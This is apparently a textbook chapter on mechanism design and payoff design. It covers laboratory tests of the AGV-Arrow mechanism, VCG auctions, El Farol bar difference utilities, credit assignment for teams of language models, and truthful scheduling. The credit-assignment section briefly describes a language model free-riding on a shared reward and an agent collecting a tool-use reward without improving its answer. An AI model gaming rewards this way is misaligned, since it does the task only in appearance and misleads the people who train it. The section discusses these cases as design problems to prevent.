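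### AGV-Arrow against a majority vote

Hoffmann and Renes tested the AGV-Arrow mechanism with 150 subjects at the University of Mannheim. Subjects played 18 rounds in groups of three, with new partners each time. In each round, a subject's value for the project was equally likely to be any of four amounts, and everyone knew these odds. Under AGV-Arrow, subjects had to report one of the four amounts, and the instructions included a table of all possible payments. The experimenters paid subjects for one randomly chosen round, plus €9 for showing up. Subjects took home €9.40 on average.

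The main alternative was a simple majority vote, which does not measure how strongly people feel. If three people value a project at −€1, −€1 and €7, they reject it by two votes to one, although it would bring the group a net €5. AGV-Arrow should do better in such cases, and its advantage should be largest when one possible value is much further from zero than the others.

The next table shows the average gain per group in euros. The laboratory figures are based on the subjects' observed reports and votes, with each combination of values weighted by its probability.

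| Possible values | AGV-Arrow, theory | AGV-Arrow, laboratory | Vote, theory | Vote, laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 1, 3 | 1.59 | 1.18 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| −3, −1, 1, 7 | 4.36 | 3.84 | 3.75 | 3.68 |
| −7, −1, 1, 3 | 1.36 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| −3, −2, −1, 7 | 3.28 | 2.93 | 2.02 | 2.24 |

AGV-Arrow lost between 11% and 32% of its theoretical gain. It beat the vote in three of the four settings but did worse in the symmetric one, where the vote was already close to perfect. AGV-Arrow groups made the efficient decision in 189 of 223 cases (85%), and voting groups did so in 164 of 212 (77%). The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the settings are tested separately, it is significant only in the last row of the table, where AGV-Arrow groups made the efficient decision in 24 of 26 cases and voting groups in 16 of 25.

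Most of the lost gain came from subjects who reported the wrong sign. Subjects could easily mix up 3 and −3, so Hoffmann and Renes added the setting in the last row, where no two values have the same size. Some still reported the wrong sign. In every setting, people who disliked the project sometimes claimed to like it, but the reverse almost never happened. Hoffmann and Renes suggest that some subjects leaned towards going ahead with the project, and they found little evidence that misunderstanding was to blame.

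For every possible value, the honest report was a best reply to the reports the subjects actually gave, and usually it was the only one. The incentive to report honestly therefore held despite a fair amount of dishonesty. The proof does not guarantee this, because it assumes that everyone else is honest.

The subjects who most disliked the project bore much of the cost. Under AGV-Arrow, a subject who valued the project at −7 should in theory have broken even on average, but given the observed reports, such a subject lost €0.96.

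### Who wants to use the mechanism

Before each decision, subjects also chose between two rules, and the computer applied the rule chosen by one randomly selected group member. The rules included AGV-Arrow, the vote, a coin flip and never adopting the project. Subjects chose before learning their values in the first 12 rounds and after learning them in the last six.

This is the difference between the *ex ante* and *interim* participation constraints, and the subjects responded to it much as the theory predicts. Before they knew their values, they overwhelmingly preferred AGV-Arrow or the vote to the coin flip or to no project. Once they knew their values, most of those who disliked the project chose the rule that excluded it, and everyone with a value of −7 or −2 did so whenever that rule was available.

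When the alternative was a coin flip, most subjects accepted AGV-Arrow or the vote, even if they disliked the project. If the possible values are −3, −1, 1 and 7, a person with a value of −3 expects to lose €1.14 under AGV-Arrow and €1.50 from a coin flip, but nothing if the project is impossible. An uncertain fallback makes it easier to agree on a better rule, as joint ownership did for Hal and Ivy.

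The preference for AGV-Arrow or the vote over the coin flip was much less uniform than the preference for no project. This variation matters if everyone has to agree to a new rule, because a single refusal would block it. Hoffmann and Renes measured preferences without giving anyone a veto, so their experiment shows how many people would object but not how a group would negotiate with them.

Subjects did not clearly prefer either AGV-Arrow or the vote. Support for AGV-Arrow was weakest in the symmetric setting, the one where it performed worse in the laboratory. Across all settings, the payoffs from subjects' actual behaviour predicted their later choices slightly better than the theoretical payoffs did. Hoffmann and Renes found no sign that subjects liked AGV-Arrow more when its payments reduced inequality.

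### Objections from auction practice

Auction designers usually call the Clarke mechanism the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, accepts that in theory it is perfectly efficient and makes honesty a dominant strategy. But he argues that its practical problems are so serious that it is of limited use to research ways of preserving the dominant strategies at the expense of other practical concerns. The laboratory results partly support this argument, because a dominant strategy is less useful to a designer if half the participants don't play it.

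In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom (2004) ask why the Vickrey auction for several items is so popular with academics and so rare in practice. One weakness they identify is low revenue. Suppose a government is selling two licences. Firm A wants both or neither and would pay 10 for the pair. Firms B and C each want one licence and would pay 12 for it. B and C win. If B had stayed away, C would still have won a licence and A would still have lost, so B's presence doesn't make the others worse off and B pays nothing. The same is true of C, so the government gives both licences away, although A was willing to pay 10.

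If C had not taken part, B would have won and paid 10. Adding C therefore reduces the revenue from 10 to zero, which is the second weakness on Ausubel and Milgrom's list. The other two are vulnerability to collusion among losing bidders and to the use of false identities. For example, a firm that values the pair at 8 would lose to A if it bid honestly, but it could win both licences without paying anything by registering as two companies that each bid 12 for one licence.

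None of this happens if every bidder treats the items as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one item never makes the bidder want less of another. Firm A doesn't treat the licences this way, because it has no use for one if the other becomes too expensive. Low revenue is a serious defect for a government that wants to raise money, but the council on Ada and Ben's street would welcome it because less money would leave the street.

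Computation is another obstacle. With 20 items, a bidder could have a different value for each of more than a million packages, and the auctioneer has to find the best way to divide the items among all the bidders. Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, point out that finding the optimal outcome is infeasible in such complex problems. A faster algorithm that finds a good but not optimal outcome can remove the incentive for honesty, because a bidder may be able to make it find a better outcome by lying.

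### Where companies use it

Online advertising is a much simpler setting for VCG because each advertiser can bid a single amount per click. By 2014, Facebook was selling advertisements through a VCG auction, and Google had implemented one for contextual advertisements, which match the content of the page they appear on. Google sold search advertisements through a *generalised second-price auction* instead, in which each advertiser pays the next-highest bid for every click.

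Suppose a page has two advertising slots, one that gets 100 clicks and one that gets 60. Three advertisers value a click at 5, 4 and 2. Under VCG, the first advertiser takes the top slot and pays the value of the clicks the others lose because of it. The second advertiser loses 40 clicks worth 4 each, and the third loses 60 worth 2 each. The first advertiser therefore pays 280 and gains 220. If it bid 3 instead, it would get the lower slot for 120 and gain only 180.

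Under the generalised second-price rule, the first advertiser pays 4 for each of its 100 clicks and gains 100 if it bids honestly. By bidding 3 instead, it would get the lower slot at 2 per click and gain 180. So bidding honestly is not a dominant strategy under that rule, although in theory the two auctions should raise about the same revenue in equilibrium.

The charges here go to the company that runs the auction, so the loss of money that troubled the street-lamp council is not a problem. Display-advertising exchanges, which sell space on many websites, also generally used second-price auctions in 2014. Google switched its exchange to first-price auctions in 2019. In those auctions the winner pays its own bid, so an advertiser that bids its true value gains nothing by winning.

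## A crowded bar: payoffs for agents that learn

Many people in the laboratory never found the report that would have paid them most. Programs that learn by trial and error can also miss their best report, but their designer can choose payoffs that are easier to learn from. Much of the early work on such payoffs used a puzzle about a bar.

The economist W. Brian Arthur posed the puzzle in 1994. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes his version, in which people decide each week whether to visit a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant only below a certain attendance. They cannot talk beforehand, so each has to predict the attendance from past weeks. A prediction that most people share will be wrong, because they all come if they expect a quiet night and stay home if they expect a crowd. Attendance in Arthur's model hovers near the threshold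 but swings widely around it.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, turned this into a design problem. Every week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights. A night with $x$ guests contributes

$$\phi(x) = x\,e^{-x/c}$$

to the world utility $G$, which adds up the seven nights. The contribution is highest at $x = c$, and they set $c = 6$. With fewer guests the bar is dull, and with more it is too full.

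They compared three payoffs for an agent whose chosen night has $x$ guests, including the agent itself:

- an equal share of the night's value, $\phi(x)/x = e^{-x/c}$
- the team payoff, $G$
- the wonderful life utility, $G$ minus what $G$ would be with the agent removed, which here comes to $\phi(x) - \phi(x-1)$

| Guests on the night | Night's value | Equal share | Wonderful life utility |
|---|---|---|---|
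| 5 | 2.173 | 0.435 | 0.119 |
| 6 | 2.207 | 0.368 | 0.034 |
| 7 | 2.180 | 0.311 | −0.027 |
| 12 | 1.624 | 0.135 | −0.135 |
| 24 | 0.440 | 0.018 | −0.058 |

The sixth guest adds about 0.034 to the night's value and the seventh subtracts about 0.027, so the wonderful life utility is positive for the sixth and negative for the seventh. An equal share of the night's value is positive for both.

Agents who want the largest share therefore keep moving to emptier nights until every night has 24 guests, and $G$ is only 3.08. The best arrangement puts six guests on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. This overcrowds one night to keep the others uncrowded, and raises $G$ to 13.24.

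If the agents were people who cared about their own share, most would object to this arrangement, since the 132 get almost nothing. A designer of programs does not need the programs' consent to any arrangement. The even spread is Pareto efficient for a single week without payments, because any other arrangement makes at least one night more crowded. But if the guests took turns on the good nights, each would average 0.079 a week instead of 0.018.

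### When a payoff points the right way

The equal shares add up to exactly $G$, so any change that helps every agent also raises $G$. That sounds like what a designer wants, but it says nothing about an agent that helps itself at the others' expense. Wolpert and colleagues instead require the payoffs to be factored. In symbols, for each agent $i$ and any two joint actions $z$ and $z'$ that differ only in agent $i$'s action,

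$$g_i(z) \ge g_i(z') \iff G(z) \ge G(z').$$

Equal shares fail this test. An agent that moves from the night with 132 guests to a night with six raises its share from almost zero to 0.311 but lowers $G$ by 0.027.

Every difference utility $g_i(z) = G(z) - D(z_{-i})$ passes. Since $z$ and $z'$ contain the same actions by the other agents, the subtracted terms cancel:

$$g_i(z) - g_i(z') = G(z) - G(z') - \big[D(z_{-i}) - D(z'_{-i})\big] = G(z) - G(z').$$

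A difference utility pays the agent $G - D$, where $D$ does not depend on the agent's action. When the agent changes its action, its payoff and $G$ therefore change by the same amount. The team payoff has $D = 0$, and for the wonderful life utility $D$ is the value of $G$ without the agent. Some factored payoffs are not difference utilities. For example, the cube of $G$ rises exactly when $G$ does, but by a different amount.

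A factored system can get stuck at an arrangement that only a joint move would improve. That cannot happen in this bar, with 168 guests and seven nights, because the best arrangement is the only one from which no agent can raise $G$ by moving alone. From the even spread, for instance, moving one guest to another night raises $G$ slightly, because an extra guest does less harm on a more crowded night. Once one night is fuller than the rest, the surplus guests do best to join it.

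The proof treats each week separately, which can be a mistake when agents influence each other over time. Suppose one agent, the copier, always repeats the choice that another agent, the leader, made the week before. If the leader joins a night with five guests, it adds 0.034 to $G$ that week. The next week, the copier follows and becomes the seventh guest. Removing only the leader from the record leaves the copier's visit in place, so the subtracted term depends on what the leader did.

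Wolpert and colleagues call everything an agent influences its *effect set*. They prove that the wonderful life utility is factored over time if the designer removes the whole effect set, even if the resulting history could never have happened. The designer therefore does not have to simulate the system without the agent, and needs only the formula for $G$, the record of what everyone did and an estimate of who influenced whom. In the bar, an agent influences the others only through small changes in what they learn, so removing just its own visits is a good approximation.

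In *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer tried a different remedy for copying. They studied leaders and followers, and regrouped the agents during the run so that agents with strong effects on each other ended up sharing one payoff. They report optimal performance.

### When an agent can find its best action

Suppose one agent joins a night that had five guests and, in the same week, another agent leaves the most crowded night for an empty one. $G$ rises by about 0.88, but the first agent's choice accounts for only 0.034 of that. Under the team payoff, the first agent receives the whole increase and may conclude that its choice was excellent. Under the wonderful life utility, it receives 0.034, whatever happens on the other nights.

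The wonderful life utility is therefore more learnable than the team payoff, by a factor of about 11 under the 1999 definition.

A later definition, from Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, considers an agent that is choosing between two actions $a$ and $b$:

$$\Lambda_i(g_i; a, b) = \frac{\big|\,\mathbb{E}[g_i \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[g_i \mid b]\,\big|}{\sqrt{\sum_{a'} f(a')\,\mathrm{Var}[g_i \mid a']}}.$$

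The numerator is the difference in the agent's average payoff between the two actions. The denominator is the noise around those averages, caused by changes in the other agents' behaviour. The weights $f(a')$ add up to one and give the importance of each action. Tumer and Wolpert state that if one payoff is more learnable than another for every pair of actions, it leads the agent, on average and with suitable scaling, to actions that rank higher among its alternatives.

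A payoff that is easy to learn from does not necessarily serve the global goal. An equal share is easy to learn from because it depends only on the night the agent attends, but agents that learn from it spread themselves evenly across the nights and overcrowd every one.

### The aristocrat utility

A designer can look for the most learnable payoff among the difference utilities. If an agent's action does not influence what the others do in the same week, changing $D$ shifts the average payoffs of $a$ and $b$ by the same amount. The numerator of the formula therefore stays the same, and only the noise depends on $D$.

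Let $G_a$ be the value of $G$ when agent $i$ takes action $a$, which varies with the others' actions. Let $\bar G = \sum_a f(a)\,G_a$ be the weighted average over agent $i$'s possible actions. The noise to minimise is $\sum_a f(a)\,\mathrm{Var}(G_a - D)$. Splitting $G_a - D$ into $(G_a - \bar G) + (\bar G - D)$ turns it into

$$\sum_a f(a)\,\mathrm{Var}(G_a - \bar G) + \mathrm{Var}(\bar G - D).$$

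The cross terms cancel because the deviations $G_a - \bar G$ have a weighted average of zero. $D$ appears only in the last term, and that term is zero if $D = \bar G$. The result is the *aristocrat utility*:

$$AU_i(z) = G(z) - \sum_a f(a)\,G(a, z_{-i}).$$

This payoff is the difference between what the agent's action achieved and what its average action would have achieved. The designer can add any constant to it.

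In the best arrangement at the bar, an agent on a night with six guests adds 0.034. It would subtract 0.027 on any of the other five good nights and make almost no difference on the sacrificed night. If all seven nights have equal weight, its average contribution is −0.015, so its aristocrat utility is 0.049.

The agent needs the attendance on all seven nights to calculate this, but only one night's attendance to calculate the wonderful life utility. When $G$ is complicated, averaging over all possible actions can also take a lot of computing.

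A compromise is to compare the agent's action with some fixed action other than staying away. Any fixed action, even an impossible one, gives a factored payoff. Tumer and Wolpert recommend the agent's average action, which in the bar would be a seventh of a visit on every night. This replaces the average of $G$ with the value of $G$ at the average action. They report that it almost always gives much better results than removing the agent.

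### What the early experiments found

Each agent in the 1999 experiment kept an estimate of the payoff from each of the seven nights. After a visit, it moved the estimate for that night part of the way towards the payoff it had just received. It then picked the next night at random, favouring nights with higher estimates, and this preference grew stronger over the weeks.

The attendance and average weekly score in a typical run at week 2,000 were as follows:

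| Payoff | Attendance | Weekly $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wonderful life utility | six guests on each of six nights, 132 on the other | 13.05 |
| Team payoff | between the other two in quality | 6.01 |
| Equal share | evenly spread | 3.25 |

The team payoff eventually led to the best arrangement too, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the wonderful life utility. In a second version, where only one night of the week had any value, the team payoff took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the wonderful life utility. With equal shares, nearly everyone crowded into the one valuable night. The results for both versions are averages over 50 runs.

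In the second version, the team payoff did well at week 2,000 with few agents and worse as their number grew, while the wonderful life utility was hardly affected. If the others' effects on $G$ are independent and about equally large, the noise in the team payoff grows with the square root of their number, while one agent's own contribution gets no larger. An agent then needs a number of weeks proportional to the number of agents to average out the noise, and the others change their habits during those weeks as they learn.

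The agents used the same learning settings for all three payoffs. Settings chosen for the team payoff might have improved its results, but they could hardly have removed the noise.

Two experiments from 2003 tested these payoffs on ordinary optimisation problems instead of bars. Tumer and Wolpert considered a collection of faulty measuring devices, each with its own fixed error, and looked for a subset whose errors nearly cancel. Devices with errors of 3, −2 and −1 are all inaccurate, but their average is exact. One agent per device decided whether to include it. With 100 devices and 200 rounds, agents with the aristocrat utility did best, while agents with the team payoff did worse than a simple search that changed the selection at random and kept any improvement. With 1,000 devices, the aristocrat utility beat that search by a factor of twenty. The wonderful life utility did less well,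 and as the collection grew, its results improved only about as fast as those of a random selection.

Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, had agents pack items into as few bins as possible, with one agent choosing the bin for each item. They compared the agents with simulated annealing, a standard search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck, and also combined the two. These are the results for 20 items after 200 steps:

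| Method | Average number of bins | Runs within one bin of the best result |
|---|---|---|
| Wonderful life utility with annealing | 3.32 | 72% |
| Wonderful life utility alone | 3.52 | 64% |
| Annealing alone | 6.00 | 0% |
| Team payoff, with or without annealing | 7.84 | 0% |

Here, too, agents with the team payoff did worse than a search with no learning. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari attributed part of this to the extra tuning they had given simulated annealing. They also expected that their combined method would rarely be the best for any particular problem. Their comparison used general-purpose methods, not the best bin-packing algorithms of the time.

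### Credit in teams of language models

Researchers now usually call this problem *credit assignment*. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025) defines it as how an agent can tell which past actions or components led to a reward, and notes that shared rewards make this harder. The agents are often language models that divide up a task, for example with one planning and others writing and testing code. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that credit must then be split across agents as well as over time.

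The scale makes the old difficulty with team payoffs worse. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) mentions Agent Swarm, a system from the developer of the Kimi models, whose runs contain up to 1,500 coordinated steps. A single reward at the end gives little information about any one of those steps. Giving every message equal credit rewards routine chatter as much as the message that decided the outcome. The review cites C3, a method whose designers favour counterfactual credit for individual messages because a few messages account for most of the result.

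The measure of credit in *The Trace Is the State* (2026) is close to the aristocrat utility. For a message $a$ sent after the history $h$, with final reward $R$, it is

$$A = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h, a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid h].$$

The second term averages over every message the agent might have sent at that point, weighting each by how likely the agent was to send it. This baseline is the same for every message, so it leaves their ranking unchanged, just as $D$ does in a difference utility.

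A common shortcut is to delete an agent and see how much worse the team does. *The Trace Is the State* objects that deletion also changes what every later agent receives. If the planner disappears, the programmer gets different instructions, so the comparison measures more than the effect of the planner's last message. This is the effect-set problem again. Wolpert and colleagues could remove an agent from the record and recalculate $G$ from a formula. A team of language models usually has no such formula, so the designer has to either predict what would have followed a different message or rerun the rest of the task with that message.

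Running everything again takes a lot of computation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes using counterfactual credit to stop free-riding, where one model does the work and the other collects the shared reward. According to the paper, the plain method takes too much computation for long outputs, so its method, CCPO, uses simpler baselines that depend on each agent's role and on how the agents are connected. CCPO can often calculate these baselines from text the models have already produced.

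*From Reasoning to Agentic* compares which difficulties the methods can handle. It rates C3 and CCPO as directly addressing intermediate steps that nobody can check and decision points where one choice settles the outcome. It rates them as only partly addressing long tasks and unpredictable environments, and as not addressing situations in which agents see only part of what is going on.

Some recent methods combine several kinds of payoff. SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), gives every agent the sum of three rewards: the team's reward for a correct answer, a reward for the agent's own marginal contribution, and a reward for using tools properly. The second is based on the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over all the orders in which the team could have assembled. Adding the team reward to a difference utility preserves the agent's incentive to raise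 $G$, because the sum still rises exactly when $G$ does. Adding the tool-use reward may not preserve this property, because an agent could earn it with proper tool calls that don't improve the answer.

Marginal contributions also provide little information when agents can replace each other. Suppose a box is worth 10 if at least two robots lift it. If exactly two are lifting, removing either one loses the 10, so each has a wonderful life utility of 10. If three are lifting, removing any one changes nothing, so each gets zero and has no reason to stay, but if two leave at once, the box falls. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with joint effects by splitting the total reward into parts that particular groups produce together and assigning credit at several group sizes.

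### The same algebra as a Groves payment

A Groves payoff, like a difference utility, is a total minus a term the agent cannot affect. In full, agent $i$ ends up with

$$\Big[v_i(d^*(w)) + \sum_{j\neq i} w_j(d^*(w))\Big] + h_i(w_{-i}).$$

The bracket corresponds to $G$ in $G(z) - D(z_{-i})$, the reports to the actions, and $h_i$ to $-D$.

The bracket contains the others' reports, though, and these may be false. Suppose Ada values the street lamp at 2 but claims 6, and Ben's true loss is 3. With $h_i = 0$, Ben gets 3 by reporting honestly and 0 by claiming a loss of 7. But if he reports honestly, the lamp is built and does more harm than good, which the lie would have prevented. Parkes (2004) notes in *On Learnable Mechanism Design* that Groves payoffs are not always factored when other agents lie. They are factored when the others are honest, and in either case an agent does best by telling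 the truth.

The Clarke mechanism and the wonderful life utility both compare the world with and without the agent. For the world without the agent, the Clarke mechanism uses the value of the decision that would be best for the others, while the wonderful life utility keeps the others' actions unchanged.

At the bar, the wonderful life utility and the Clarke-style payoff are quite different. If an agent on one of the six good nights in the best arrangement is removed and the others stay put, its night drops to five guests and $G$ falls by 0.034, so its wonderful life utility is 0.034. If the designer instead rearranges the remaining 167 agents as well as possible, one of the 132 on the crowded night takes the empty place and $G$ is still 13.24, so the Clarke-style payoff is practically zero.

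Both payoffs are factored, but the Clarke-style one is a poor choice for learning agents. It subtracts the best value that the other 167 agents can reach, which is always 13.24, whatever they are currently doing. Subtracting a constant removes none of the noise, so the payoff is exactly as hard to learn from as the team payoff. The designer would also have to find the best arrangement to calculate the payoff, and could then tell the agents where to go.

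Parkes points out that the two comparisons coincide when the agents' actions are reports and a central rule then makes the decision. If Ada reports 6 and Ben reports −7, there is no lamp and the total value is zero. With only Ada's report, the council's rule would choose the lamp, for a total of 6. Ben's wonderful life utility is therefore 0 − 6 = −6, the same as his payoff under the Clarke mechanism.

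Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari tested a payoff they describe as essentially the Groves mechanism. Their agents represented people who each chose three out of four music formats and were happier if their friends chose the same ones. One version of the wonderful life utility compared each agent's choice with choosing no format, and another compared it with choosing all four. They report that the second improved $G$ more than a hundred times as fast as the first, and they take this as a sign of the shortcomings of economics-like algorithms. *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, by Wolpert and Tumer, claims a similar advantage for the aristocrat utility in its abstract.

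These results are not evidence against using Groves mechanisms to get honest reports. Both versions in the music experiment are difference utilities, so an agent's best choice is the same under each, and only the speed of learning differs. The Groves family also allows any $h_i$, including one that compares an agent's action with its average action.

Unlike Groves payments, which are money, the payoffs at the bar are only numbers that the programs use to learn. The wonderful life utilities add up to about 1.2 in the best arrangement and about −9.8 when the agents are evenly spread. Nobody has to provide the first amount or collect the second, so the street-lamp council's budget problem does not arise.

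### Groves payments that are easier to learn from

Parkes proposed bringing this idea back into mechanism design. Economists usually choose $h_i$ to raise revenue or to make participation attractive. Parkes suggested choosing it so that simple learning agents find the honest report sooner. The designer can do this because honesty is a dominant strategy under any $h_i$.

His version replaces agent $i$'s report with an average one, $\bar v_i$, and works out what the mechanism would then have decided. If that decision is $\bar d$, then

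$$h_i(w_{-i}) = -\Big[\bar v_i(\bar d) + \sum_{j\neq i} w_j(\bar d)\Big].$$

This is the wonderful life utility with the average action as the comparison. In an auction for one item, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average value is 0.5, so the winner pays the larger of 0.5 and the second-highest bid. If the highest bid is below 0.5, every loser pays the difference between that bid and 0.5.

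Parkes simulated this auction with agents that learned much as those at the bar did. Each could report between 60% and 110% of its true value. He tuned the learning settings separately for each payment rule, which removes the doubt about the 1999 comparison. The team payoff, meaning a Groves mechanism with $h_i = 0$, still did worst. With five bidders, the new rule was slightly better than the Clarke mechanism, mostly in the early rounds, and with three it was clearly better.

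The number of bidders matters because the winner's payment differs between the two rules only when the second-highest bid is below 0.5. With honest bids, this happens in half of auctions with three bidders and in about 19% of those with five. In a second simulation, agents reported how well they tolerated crowds, and the mechanism used their reports to select who should go to the bar. The new rule beat the Clarke mechanism there with both four and eight agents. The gains in efficiency were at most a few percentage points, since even the weaker rules came close to the best outcome. Parkes tested programs, so the results do not show that people like the laboratory subjects would also learn faster.

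Under the new payments, agents who are free to stay away can lose money by taking part. If three bidders value the item at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the winner pays 0.5 for something worth 0.4 and each loser pays 0.1, so all three lose 0.1. None of them would have lost anything under the Clarke mechanism. The ex post participation constraint therefore fails. Parkes shows that the ex ante constraint still holds in this auction, so bidders who must sign up before learning their values would not expect to lose by joining.

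## Jobs on machines: what changes when the designer sets the agents' goals

The street lamp example involved people with their own preferences, and the bar example involved programs whose preferences the designer wrote. Giving both kinds of agent the same task makes it easier to compare the two methods directly. Suppose a designer wants a set of jobs finished as early as possible and can divide them among $n$ parallel machines. The *makespan* is the time at which the last machine finishes. The machines may belong to firms that know their own speeds, or the designer may own the machines and write their programs.

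### Firms that own their machines

Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, studied the version with firms. Each firm knows how long its machine needs for each job, and an hour of work costs it one unit of money, so its value for a schedule is minus the hours its machine works. These values sum to minus the total work, so a Groves mechanism minimises total work, not the makespan. It gives each job to the machine that needs the least time for it, however many jobs that machine already has.

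Suppose five machines have five identical jobs to do. The first machine needs 1 hour per job and the others need 1.01. A Groves mechanism gives all five jobs to the first machine, which finishes after 5 hours. If each machine did one job, they would all finish within 1.01 hours, with 0.04 hours more work in total. The AGV-Arrow mechanism makes the same decision as a Groves mechanism, so the jobs also take 5 hours.

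MinWork, the Groves mechanism that Nisan and Ronen analyse, is in effect a separate second-price auction for each job. It pays the winner an amount equal to the time the second-fastest machine would have needed, so the first firm receives 5.05 for 5 hours of work.

MinWork's makespan is never more than $n$ times the best possible makespan. Let $W$ be the total work under MinWork. No machine works longer than $W$, so the makespan is at most $W$. Every other schedule takes at least as much total work, so at least one of its $n$ machines must work for $W/n$ or longer.

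### Why payments alone cannot do better

The designer could instead compute the schedule with the shortest makespan and look for payments that get the firms to report honestly. Nisan and Ronen showed that this fails even with two firms.

Once the other firm's report is fixed, a firm's payment can depend only on which jobs it gets, as with Ada's charge for the lamp. The mechanism therefore offers the firm a price list, with one price for each set of jobs. If honesty is a dominant strategy, an honest firm must get the set for which its payment minus its time is largest.

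Suppose there are four jobs that each take an hour on either machine, and the mechanism gives two to each firm. Now suppose firm 1's times change to 0.01 hours for each job it has and 1.01 hours for each of the others. Firm 2's report is the same, so firm 1's price list is too. The set of jobs firm 1 already had now takes it 1.98 hours less, and no other set's time has fallen by as much. Firm 1 must therefore keep exactly those two jobs. It finishes in 0.02 hours, while firm 2 works for 2 hours. Moving one job from firm 2 to firm 1 would cut the makespan to 1.03 hours, but no payments can make the mechanism do that.

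A similar argument covers uneven splits, so no deterministic mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy can guarantee less than twice the best makespan. MinWork's guarantee is therefore the best possible for two machines. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that it is also the best possible for any number of machines $n$, meaning that no such mechanism can guarantee less than $n$ times the best makespan. They proved this for mechanisms that price each job separately and for those whose price for a set of jobs depends only on the reported times for those jobs.

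The general question stayed open for more than twenty years. Other researchers raised the lower bound from 2 to 2.41, 2.61, 2.75 and then 3, and later to about the square root of $n$. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) proved in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* that the bound is $n$, even with unlimited computing time.

They look for a case in which one central machine gets work that the others should share. Consider $n-1$ jobs that the central machine can do. Each of the other machines can do one of these jobs in time $z$ and would take extremely long over the rest. For each job there is a threshold, and the central machine gets the job if its reported time is below it. Christodoulou and colleagues show that a large enough collection of jobs contains $n-1$ with two properties:

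- Their thresholds add up to about $(n-1)z$ or more.
- The central machine gets all of them when its times are just below the thresholds.

The central machine then works for about $(n-1)z$, although the other machines could have finished the jobs in $z$ by working in parallel. Adding a job of length $z$ that only the central machine can do raises its time to $nz$ and leaves the best makespan at $z$. Most of the proof deals with the second property, because the threshold for one job can change when the central machine's time for another job changes.

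The theorem covers the worst case and relies on each firm having a separate private time for every job. Christodoulou and colleagues note that an honest mechanism can reach the best makespan exactly if everyone knows the job sizes and each firm has only one private speed. This would apply to the five machines above if the designer knew in advance that the jobs were identical. They also mention a result that, for random job times and under some symmetry assumptions, the loss from a Groves mechanism grows only about as fast as $\log n/\log\log n$.

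Lotteries also help, but not by much. For two machines, Nisan and Ronen toss a coin for each job to pick a favoured machine, which gets the job unless it needs more than 4/3 of the other machine's time. Honesty is best however the coins land, and the average makespan is at most 1.75 times the best. Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*, consider any number $n$ of machines and a weaker requirement, *truthfulness in expectation*, under which honesty must give each firm the best average payoff over the mechanism's coin tosses, whatever the other firms report. They prove that no such mechanism can guarantee less than $(n+1)/2$ times the best makespan, and an earlier mechanism achieves $(n+5)/2$. With 100 machines, the best possible factor is between 50.5 and 52.5, compared with 100 without lotteries.

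Wang and colleagues' proof measures how much one job's placement depends on which other jobs are present. They show that the designer can replace any such mechanism with one that has nearly the same guarantee and in which no effect requires the joint presence of $n$ or more jobs. A mechanism with this limit cannot adjust sharply enough when many small jobs arrive at once.

### Paying for observed times

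The designer would like each firm's payoff to be minus the makespan, since every firm would then want the best schedule. In principle, the designer can achieve this by paying each firm for the hours it works and subtracting the makespan. But if the designer relies on reported hours, a firm can gain by exaggerating them.

The designer may, however, be able to see how long each job took once it is done. Nisan and Ronen call a mechanism that uses such observations a *mechanism with verification*. The firms report their times, the designer picks the schedule with the shortest makespan according to the reports, and the firms do the work. Firm $i$ then receives

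$$t_i = (\text{hours firm } i \text{ actually worked}) - M_i,$$

where $M_i$ is the makespan of the chosen schedule, calculated from firm $i$'s observed times and the other firms' reported times. The payment for hours worked cancels the firm's cost, which leaves it with $-M_i$. If the firm reports honestly, the designer picks the schedule that minimises exactly this $M_i$. Working slowly can only increase it. Honest reporting and prompt work are therefore best whatever the other firms report.

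In Nisan and Ronen's example, two firms can do three jobs in the following times, say in minutes:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| Firm B | 100 | 60 | 100 |

If both are honest, A does jobs 1 and 3 in 55 minutes and B does job 2 in 60. The makespan is 60, so each firm's payoff is −60. Firm A could try three kinds of cheating:

- It could claim to need 200 minutes for job 3 to avoid doing it. Firm B would get the job and take 100 minutes, and A's payoff would fall to −100.
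- It could claim to need only 4 minutes for job 2 to win it. It would then get all three jobs, which really take it 85 minutes, and end with −85.
- It could report honestly but take 100 minutes over its two jobs. Its payoff would again be −100.

A firm that could stay away would not accept a payoff of −60. The designer can fix this by adding to each firm's payment the best makespan the others could achieve without it, which the firm cannot affect. Without A, firm B would need 260 minutes, and without B, firm A would need 85. A's payoff therefore rises to 200 and B's to 25, but the designer now pays a total of 340 for work that costs the firms 115.

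Nisan and Ronen found a way to reduce what the designer pays. A firm's payoff so far has been its contribution, the amount by which it shortens the makespan. The designer can replace this amount with any function that always rises with it, even one that never exceeds a penny, without changing how the firm ranks its options. In practice, a penny might be too little to motivate a firm, since laboratory subjects often misreported when doing so cost them little or nothing.

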